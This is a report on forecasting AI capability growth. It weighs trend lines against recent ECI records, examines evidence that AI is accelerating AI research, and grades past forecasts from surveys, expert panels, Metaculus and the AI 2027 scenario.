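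Changing the weights would not have fixed the forecast. An average of 165.2 and 167.9 always lies between them, so the best possible result was 167.9, with all the weight on the trend. To reach 174, the forecaster would have needed a weight of about −220% on the recent score and 320% on the trend. Nothing in the data justified treating a frontier below the line as a sign that the next model would land far above it.

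Epoch AI switched to the Bayesian version of the ECI between the forecast and the outcome, so the comparison needs to be checked for the effect of that change. The two fixed points stayed the same, so Epoch AI did not deliberately rescale the index. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

Some of the leading models' scores moved further over the autumn. Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief* put it at 166. That issue came out before the switch, so new data or ordinary refitting must have caused the change. Astra gained three points.

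If the whole upper part of the scale had stretched as much as Astra's score did, the trend line for 9 November would have been at about 171 on the new scale, still three points below Fable 5.2. So revisions could explain up to half of the trend line's miss, but only if they affected the other record-setting models as much as they affected Astra.

Much of the remaining difference between the three forecasts comes from how they treat the summer. By 1 September, 84 days had passed without a new record, longer than all but two of the earlier gaps. Carrying the frontier forward from that date assumes that the companies made no progress in that time and then resumed their normal pace. With drift of 4 points over a year, the outcome was 5.1 standard deviations above that forecast, which should happen less than once in a million tries. Counting growth from Fable 5's release instead reduces the difference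 to 2.2 standard deviations, which is still a large surprise but has about a 1-in-60 chance of happening.

The signal in the weight formula should be the last record plus expected growth since its release, at least when the record is a few months old and no company has reported trouble with its next model. A long gap since the last record is some evidence of a slowdown, but it can also mean that several companies are about to release models at once.

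Epoch AI's interval for the next record did much better than the blended forecast, with its upper end almost exactly at Fable 5.2's score. It extended 6.0 points above the line but only 3.5 below, so it allowed more for a strong model than a symmetrical bell curve of the same width would have. The blend's interval was narrower partly because the formula treated the two forecasts as independent and so counted their agreement as extra evidence. They agreed to within three points mainly because they used the same records and the same slope. A single model's score of 174 isn't enough to show whether the slope has also changed.

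An average that included a higher forecast could have come closer. In April 2026, when the frontier was around 160, Manifold's traders thought the year's highest score was most likely to fall between 170 and 175, at 28%, and gave a 45% chance to scores of 175 or more. Their median was about 174, four points above the year-end value of the trend line that Epoch AI fitted in September. An equally weighted average of the two would have been 172, which Fable 5.2 passed with seven weeks of the year left.

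## When should a forecaster stop trusting the trend?

Claude Fable 5.2 scored six points above the trend line, which a forecaster can interpret in three ways. The gap may be noise, in which case capability is still on the old line. It may be a one-off jump, after which progress continues at the old pace from a higher level. Or progress may have sped up, making the trend line steeper. The last two are *trend breaks*, which are lasting changes in the level or slope of a trend.

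The table shows the highest published ECI score that each reading implies, counting from 9 November 2026. It uses 14.2 points a year for the old pace and twice that for the new slope.

| Reading of the 174 | After one month | After six months | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 174 | 175 | 182 |
| One-off jump | 175 | 181 | 188 |
| New slope | 176 | 188 | 202 |

If the score was noise, the record stays at 174 until the old trend line reaches that level in April 2027. For a question that resolves within a month, the three readings give nearly the same forecast, and the forecaster can accept the new score without deciding what caused it. Over a year, the gap between the forecasts for a jump and a new slope grows to 14 points, as much as a normal year of progress. The forecaster can't tell these two apart from one score and needs either later records or some knowledge of the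 cause.

### The break of September 2024

The best-documented trend break in AI came with the first reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier rose by about 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and by 14 points a year among reasoning models. The reasoning trend line also starts higher, at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini. That is almost five points above the non-reasoning line on the same date.

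o1-mini's own score gave little warning of this. It was 136.6, and the 90% interval around the non-reasoning line reached about 137.7 that week. The next record, o1's 142.7 in December, was 3.5 points above the interval. Epoch AI calculated these intervals later, using models released up to February 2025. A forecaster in 2024 had fewer data and probably a wider interval, so even o1 might not have stood out.

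Suppose a forecaster did notice o1 but treated it as a one-off jump, with growth then continuing at the old pace. That forecast would have been 146.8 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. Assuming the new pace would have given 151.7, so after eight months both forecasts were still within about three points of the actual score. By June 2026, when the record was 162.5, the old-pace forecast would have been about 10 points too low and the new-pace forecast about one point too high.

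### Which curves predicted later scores?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) backtested several growth curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index made from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Taking the logarithm turns exponential growth in the time horizon into a straight line.

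The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

| Curve | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Straight line | The pace never changes |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning and non-reasoning models each have their own level and pace |
| Line with at most one break | The fitting software decides whether and when the pace changed |
| Line with a logarithmic term | The pace rises, but more and more slowly |
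| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The pace rises in line with a power of time |
| Exponential | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | The score becomes infinite on a finite date |

They fitted each curve to the early data, predicted all later scores, then added one observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. They measured the errors for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. They had decided beforehand that the six-month error would be the main test. Frequent releases can look like faster progress, so they prepared the data in four ways, including one that used only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

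Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But for each measure, several upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Curves that are hard to tell apart over six months can give very different forecasts for three years ahead.

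The two-line model also benefited from hindsight. By April 2026 everyone knew that reasoning models mattered, but a forecaster in 2024 would have had to guess that they deserved their own line. The label "reasoning model" is also imprecise, because within a few months developers began using more computation to answer each question, relying more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and teaching models to write out their reasoning. The data can't show which of these changes mattered most.

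The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. On that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers had not been training them to work that way. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a real break.

The measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard on both, and computers can check the answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Someone forecasting the quality of AI legal advice, for example, has little reason to assume that it began improving faster in September 2024.

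### How soon could a forecaster detect an acceleration?

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly they could detect an acceleration in AI capabilities with an index like the ECI. They simulated a series of models whose capability suddenly starts growing faster, along with benchmarks that become steadily harder, and generated the models' benchmark scores. Using only those scores, they estimated each model's capability and fitted a line with one break to the estimates for frontier models. They counted the acceleration as detected if the slope after the break was at least a chosen multiple of the slope before it.

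In simulations with moderate noise, a doubling of pace could be detected within two to three months when every model sped up. Raising the noise from half the standard level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference. Detection could easily take longer with real data, because ECI records have come 53 days apart on average and three months may contain only one or two.

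False alarms are a bigger problem. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method then reports an acceleration. Even if the method never misses a real doubling, a 38% false-alarm rate means the report raises the probability only to 23%. A forecaster who already had other reasons to put the chance at 50% would move to 72%.

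The same method did not flag the 2024 break. In the real data, Ho and colleagues found that growth had risen 1.95-fold, from roughly 8 to 16 points a year on the ECI scale, just short of their twofold threshold. They dated the break to spring 2024, several months before o1-mini was released. They recommend using the method alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further study.

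### The case for a plateau

A trend can also break downwards. METR's researchers had read the seven-month doubling of time horizons as exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that the same data supported a plateau about as well. They took the 15 record-setting models in METR's data, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

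$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and γ is the ceiling. Growth is fastest at the midpoint, where the horizon is half the ceiling, and slows after that. Their fit put the midpoint at 6 June 2025. The best models METR had tested around then had horizons of about one and a half to two hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of roughly three to four hours.

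Newer models were already above that ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the paper's data, had a horizon of nearly five hours. METR later estimated horizons of about six and a half hours for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the same date printed on the paper.

Ge and colleagues' fitting method helps explain the miss. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, which gives the few longest horizons most of the influence. On that scale, recent growth looked almost straight, like the middle of an S-curve. METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which counts every doubling equally. Ge and colleagues reported a much smaller error for their curve than for METR's line, but they acknowledged that the two were fitted to different quantities, and they tested neither on later data.

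They also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for a language model's basic ability and one for its reasoning ability. The basic-ability curve passed its midpoint in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to pass its midpoint in June 2026. This model agrees with METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it, so the results from February don't refute it. The ECI has shown no such slowdown. Its record rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, and if five points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, that is almost a fivefold increase in five months. New METR horizons would test the model more directly.

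*METR Time Horizons* reports faster growth in the same series, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, half the original figure. It adds that the faster growth could be an artefact of METR's coding tasks, since companies put so much effort into coding.

The more durable part of Ge and colleagues' argument is a proof that multiplying several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints gives roughly exponential growth until the last midpoint, followed by a plateau. On this view, exponential progress continues only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. Whether to trust the trend then depends on what comes after reasoning, and the most discussed candidate is AI that helps develop better AI.

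### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's staff looked for that cause during 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, when they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although they would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

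The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 24 points a year up to Fable 5.2, which is also 1.9 times as fast. The highest score from any company sped up less, from about 15 points a year to 22, or 1.5 times. Some of Anthropic's gain was catching up, because Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind the record when it came out. If the comparison stops at Fable 5 in June, the record rose only 1.2 times as fast as before, so the public evidence that the frontier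 is advancing faster depends heavily on the scores from November.

According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers are confident that growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, and think other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

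By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research in its own work, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October. AI had automated some components, with humans still involved. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

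Both statements can be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI assistance could do a growing share of the work while the overall pace stays the same. The interview is weaker evidence for a forecaster, because a "major factor" is not a rate, and a company has commercial reasons to make that claim.

The frontier could speed up even if Google's pace stayed steady, since one company can set every record. Todd describes a similar effect in revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total grew, even though neither company had to speed up. If Anthropic is improving faster than its rivals and has now overtaken them, the frontier could advance at Anthropic's pace from here on.

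Anthropic's gain could be a one-time jump or a lasting increase in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, a more powerful model than the company's earlier ones, with no other change of pace. If Anthropic had simply used an unusual amount of compute for Mythos, progress would likely return to the old trend. Mowshowitz thinks the scores from internal models released after Mythos no longer fit a single jump. Those scores raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

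### Changing the prior before the scores change

Silver's broken leg problem applies here, since AI assistance with research is a known fact that a line through past scores doesn't include. Unlike many campaign events, it has a mechanism that forecasters can examine. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's estimate to see what would have to be true for it to be right. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

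If algorithms supply a share s of normal progress and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as usual for the overall rate of progress to double. That is three times as fast if s is a half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for experiments matter equally in improving algorithms, so researchers' productivity must rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a speed-up of two to three times, which requires researchers to be four to nine times as productive.

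Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the present figure may need to be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold productivity gain. The two figures are encouragingly close, but people often misjudge their own productivity, and the calculation would give a quite different answer if experiments mattered more than labour.

This reasoning also helps distinguish a jump from a new slope. Suppose AI assistants made researchers ten times as productive and then stopped improving. Progress would be faster at first, then slow towards its old rate as ideas became harder to find. The result would be a jump spread over many months. Without faster growth in compute, the steeper slope would last only if the assistants kept getting better. That is plausible, because each new model can help build the next, and Cotra warns that the gains could compound. If they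 did, progress would follow one of the upward-bending curves in Epoch AI's study instead of a straight line.

A forecaster can use such knowledge to update the probability of each reading. Suppose someone accepts 174 as the new level and gives a 10% chance that the slope has doubled. Evidence like METR's might raise that to 50%, even though no new model has come out. The average forecast then rises by half a point for one month ahead, 2.8 points for six months and 5.7 for twelve. The twelve-month interval should also widen, because the forecaster now considers two outcomes 14 points apart equally likely.

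The size of an effect is harder to foresee than its direction. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A forecaster who added that effect to the trend in January would have adjusted in the right direction but, if METR is correct, by far too little. Companies' own reports can lag too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

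Knowledge of causes, such as a slowdown in compute, can also justify a lower forecast. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. METR was assessing the company at the time and found it moving faster than before. A public appeal is therefore a weak reason to flatten the trend line, and a forecaster should wait for companies to cut training runs or agree to a limit. If the slope has doubled, the record should be near 188 by May 2027, while a record near 181 would point to a one-off jump.

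## What does the record of AI capability forecasts show?

Forecasters faced an earlier sudden jump at the end of 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI progress, was then collecting forecasts for the end of 2025. Some people answered before o3's result and others after it, so we can check how much the surprising score changed the forecasts and whether it changed them too much.

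### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Epoch AI, with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, analysed answers from 421 people. Nearly three quarters of the respondents had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group expected unusually fast progress.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
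|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's median forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was 20 points too low for Cybench, 13 too low for OSWorld and seven too high for SWE-bench Verified. A forecast of no progress would have been off by almost 50 points on both Cybench and OSWorld. On SWE-bench Verified, a forecast of no progress from o3's score would have been off by nine points, only slightly worse than the survey.

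Some of the outcomes are uncertain too. RE-Bench has seven tasks, but the final score covers only five. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI first listed the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecaster's error.

A few dozen respondents gave reasons for their answers. On Cybench, some did not extrapolate the trend and argued only that the tasks were hard. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking exercises attracts scrutiny. Epoch AI suspects that these two arguments made the forecasts too low. Extrapolation alone would not have corrected the error, since Pimpale and colleagues did extrapolate and still forecast only 66%.

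On SWE-bench Verified, respondents pointed out that coding suits reasoning models and that companies train specifically for this test. Some added that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve, and so forecast scores near 90%. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast almost the same score by fitting a curve. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, partly because 87% of the problems could be solved by at least one model. OpenAI's later audit makes it more plausible that faulty problems did hold scores down.

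FrontierMath gives the most direct evidence of how much weight respondents give a new score. The median forecast was about 30% below the outcome before o3 and about 10% above it afterward, so respondents raised their forecasts by about a third more than they should have. However, o3's 24% score came from OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch AI, whose tests settled the question, measured at most 18.7%. That gap of about five points is larger than the respondents' overshoot of about four. They may have given the new score a reasonable weight but failed to correct for OpenAI's results tending to run higher than Epoch AI's.

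The forecasts were worse outside benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI attributes the miss mainly to the companies' extraordinary growth, but the survey's starting figure was also out of date. It was $4.7 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. If respondents had applied the same growth to the newer figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion, so the old starting figure accounts for almost half of the miss on a ratio scale.

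Respondents also gave a median probability of 60% that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for weapons such as biological ones, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

### Did most forecasters expect slower progress?

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers, alongside *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026.

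In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared this panel's forecasts and other forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress. Experts were more accurate but still expected progress to be too slow, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd is a member of the panel and also graded his own forecasts.

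| Question | Panel's typical forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming contests) | Below Todd's | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | About 3 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
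| Work done with AI assistance | 4% by end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $225 billion by end of 2026 (all leading companies) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The timing of this comparison favours Todd's conclusion. He wrote in October 2026, and several of the forecasts were not due until December or later. A forecast could already have proved too low by then, but hardly any could have proved too high. The misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too large for the timing to explain, and the forecast for work at the end of 2025 is unaffected because it was already due.

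The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon suggests one reason for the misses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from an actual horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Whatever the experts' reasoning, their forecast matches the old pace of doubling every seven months. If the horizon instead doubled every 3.5 months, as METR found for models from 2024 and 2025, it would reach almost eight hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

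Todd explains his own errors similarly. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued. He also assumed that equal gains in percentage scores were equally hard. On the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much extra capability as going from 10% to 20%.

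The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, but writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

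Older forecasts err in the same direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about AI and other risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
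| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four events were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all of them happening. But language models improved at all of these tasks together, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake instead of four.

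Some forecasters have expected too much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having thought it plausible that METR's 50% horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025. Progress that year was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but the horizon still fell well short of eight hours. Other forecasts were accurate. The AI Digest respondents correctly forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, months before Todd forecast 32% for a year later. The "almost everyone" in Todd's title accurately describes the panels he examined, but not people who already expected fast progress.

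### Grading a scenario by its pace

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible future in detail, with dates and numbers. In the scenario, AI automates AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that was the most likely year, though their median dates were later.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions with what happened. For each prediction, they estimated how fast real progress was relative to the scenario. They concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so reality would take about ten months to get as far as the scenario does in six and a half.

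The multiplier measures the change since the starting point, so it can be low even when the score is close to the forecast. *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, which is 88% of the predicted score but only a fifth of the predicted gain.

A multiplier also depends on which forecast the grader uses. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the project's April 2025 model. Compared with the curve the project originally published, which contained an error, it was growing at 0.66 times the pace.

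The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by subject, gave each subject one value, and combined those values, which gave results from 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. According to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, seven of the 15 concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged 95%, for example, the other eight must have averaged about 58% for the overall mean to be 75%.

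Choosing an average therefore partly means choosing how much weight to put on compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo put less weight on it because they were more uncertain about how much capability a given amount of compute would produce, and because they could measure capability directly. That is reasonable for judging capability so far, but the compute forecasts had held up, which might matter to someone interested in 2029.

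Averages within a subject can also hide differences. One of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that the 80% figure for company finances combined revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with valuations, which had been behind it.

The project raised its overall estimate to about 75% in July 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the metrics and type of average used. The update included new data, but it also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor one for SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 compute predictions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from grading different predictions.

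The Automated Coder, the project's milestone for replacing a company's programmers, would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at 60%. These dates assume a constant pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo did not expect. In February they thought slower growth in compute and staff would delay the later stages, but by November they were more worried about acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's findings at Anthropic, if correct, put the speed-up from AI research assistance five months ahead of the scenario.

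Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace was still considerably faster than Lifland's own median implied, so a multiplier below one doesn't mean that the project's forecasters were too optimistic. The scenario had a superhuman coder in March 2027. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the project's earlier model gave December 2028, and Lifland's median was in 2030. At a constant pace from April 2025, reaching that milestone in mid-2030 would correspond to a multiplier of about 0.37.

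### Benchmark tasks and company tasks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam argued that benchmarks had made forecasters far too optimistic. OpenAI and Google had published data on the tasks their models complete internally. Naam used ECI scores to estimate the same models' METR time horizons at 80% success, and the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

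Naam's comparison for the best public models on 1 September gives an even larger gap. He estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

Part of this gap may come from the conversion between indexes. In May, METR measured 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview, when the ECI record was around 160. If five ECI points still correspond to one doubling, the record of 162.5 on 1 September implies about four and a half hours, not 26.7. The gap with OpenAI's figure would then still be large, at about 22-fold, and the two figures are for models from different companies.

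METR needs tasks that a computer can grade, so its tasks have clear instructions and a definite result, while work inside a company often involves missing information, changing goals and other people. Naam says this selection makes AI look more capable on benchmarks than it is in real work, and he notes that METR recognises the problem.

One objection Naam answers concerns impossible tasks, which could bias the comparison the other way. Suppose 15% of a company's tasks can't be completed, whatever their length, because the instructions are wrong or a file is missing. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, a model must then complete 94% of the possible ones, or all of them if 20% of tasks are impossible. An 80% horizon can therefore be very short even for a model that handles long tasks well, and a 50% horizon would be a fairer comparison.

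*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, estimates a much smaller gap. It suggests that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap is not growing quickly. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, it puts 50% horizons at around 20 times METR's, up from a previous estimate of about four times. So the same model can have very different horizons depending on how easily someone can check its work.

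Todd and Naam mostly answer different questions. Todd shows that forecasts of scores and revenue were too low, and Naam shows that a model with a long horizon on a benchmark can't necessarily do equally long tasks at work. A forecaster can accept both findings by predicting high benchmark scores and slower automation of ordinary work. Todd himself expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

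The two views conflict when a forecaster uses a benchmark trend to predict when AI will take over research. If Naam is right that company horizons are growing much more slowly, the forecaster has to change the trend's slope as well as its starting point. If Redwood is right, the threefold gap is less than two doublings, or about six months at METR's recent rate. Revenue is some evidence for the faster view, because customers have paid for these systems much sooner than forecasters expected. But people can pay for help with short tasks, so revenue doesn't show how long a task the models can do unaided.

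### How often did the ranges contain the answer?

AI Digest let respondents add an 80% interval to each forecast.

| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Public concern about AI | 111 | 73.0% |
| AI company revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

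Across the five benchmarks, 557 of the 684 intervals (81%) contained the outcome. This is limited evidence of excellent calibration because there were only five outcomes. A single unexpected model release near the end of the year could have moved several scores and made hundreds of intervals wrong together. Fewer than two in five of the people who answered a question gave an interval, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

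In LEAP, experts give the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues also combined the experts' individual distributions into one. Experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation in the pooled forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounted for the rest.

The pooled distribution is therefore wider than a typical expert's. If all the experts' distributions were bell curves of equal width, the pooled standard deviation would be about 1.4 times that of a single expert. An expert who publishes only a personal range leaves out the disagreement among equally informed people. But pooling doesn't help when most of the panel is wrong in the same direction. Only 23% of experts gave a median forecast of at least 90% on FrontierMath for 2030, and AI passed that score in 2026.

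Todd reports that three of his formal forecasts fell inside his intervals and two missed, both because he expected slower progress. Three out of five is normal for 50% intervals and one fewer than expected for 80% intervals. Five related questions can't show whether his intervals contain closer to 50% or 80% of outcomes.

An older set of forecasts, made as full probability distributions, did worse. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines forecasts that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. The questions had lead times from six months to more than six years, and 69 of the 111 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto reports an average log score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on the site. A positive score means the forecast beat one that spreads its probability as widely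 as possible, and about 70% of the AI forecasts did. The comparison with other questions is only rough, because some quantities are much easier to predict than others.

### What the outcomes say about weights

Metaculus forecasters underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated growth in compute. Someone who used their compute forecasts to predict capability would have started with too high an estimate of compute and still needed to raise the capability prediction, because the error was in the assumed link between compute and capability.

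The best-known compute forecast failed at the same point. In a retrospective quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the writer Scott Alexander finds that Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model came close on spending and on the price of computation. But she assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by 3.7 and the second by 243. These cases support trusting a compute trend more than the formula that turns compute into capability.

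Past forecasts provide less evidence about how to divide the weight between a trend and a recent score, because only cases in which the two gave different forecasts can help. In 2025, people who reacted to o3 slightly overshot on FrontierMath, which favours putting a little more weight on the trend. In 2026, forecasts that stayed close to the old pace were much too low, and the November ECI record was above both the trend line and the forecast from the latest score. This favours putting less weight on the trend.

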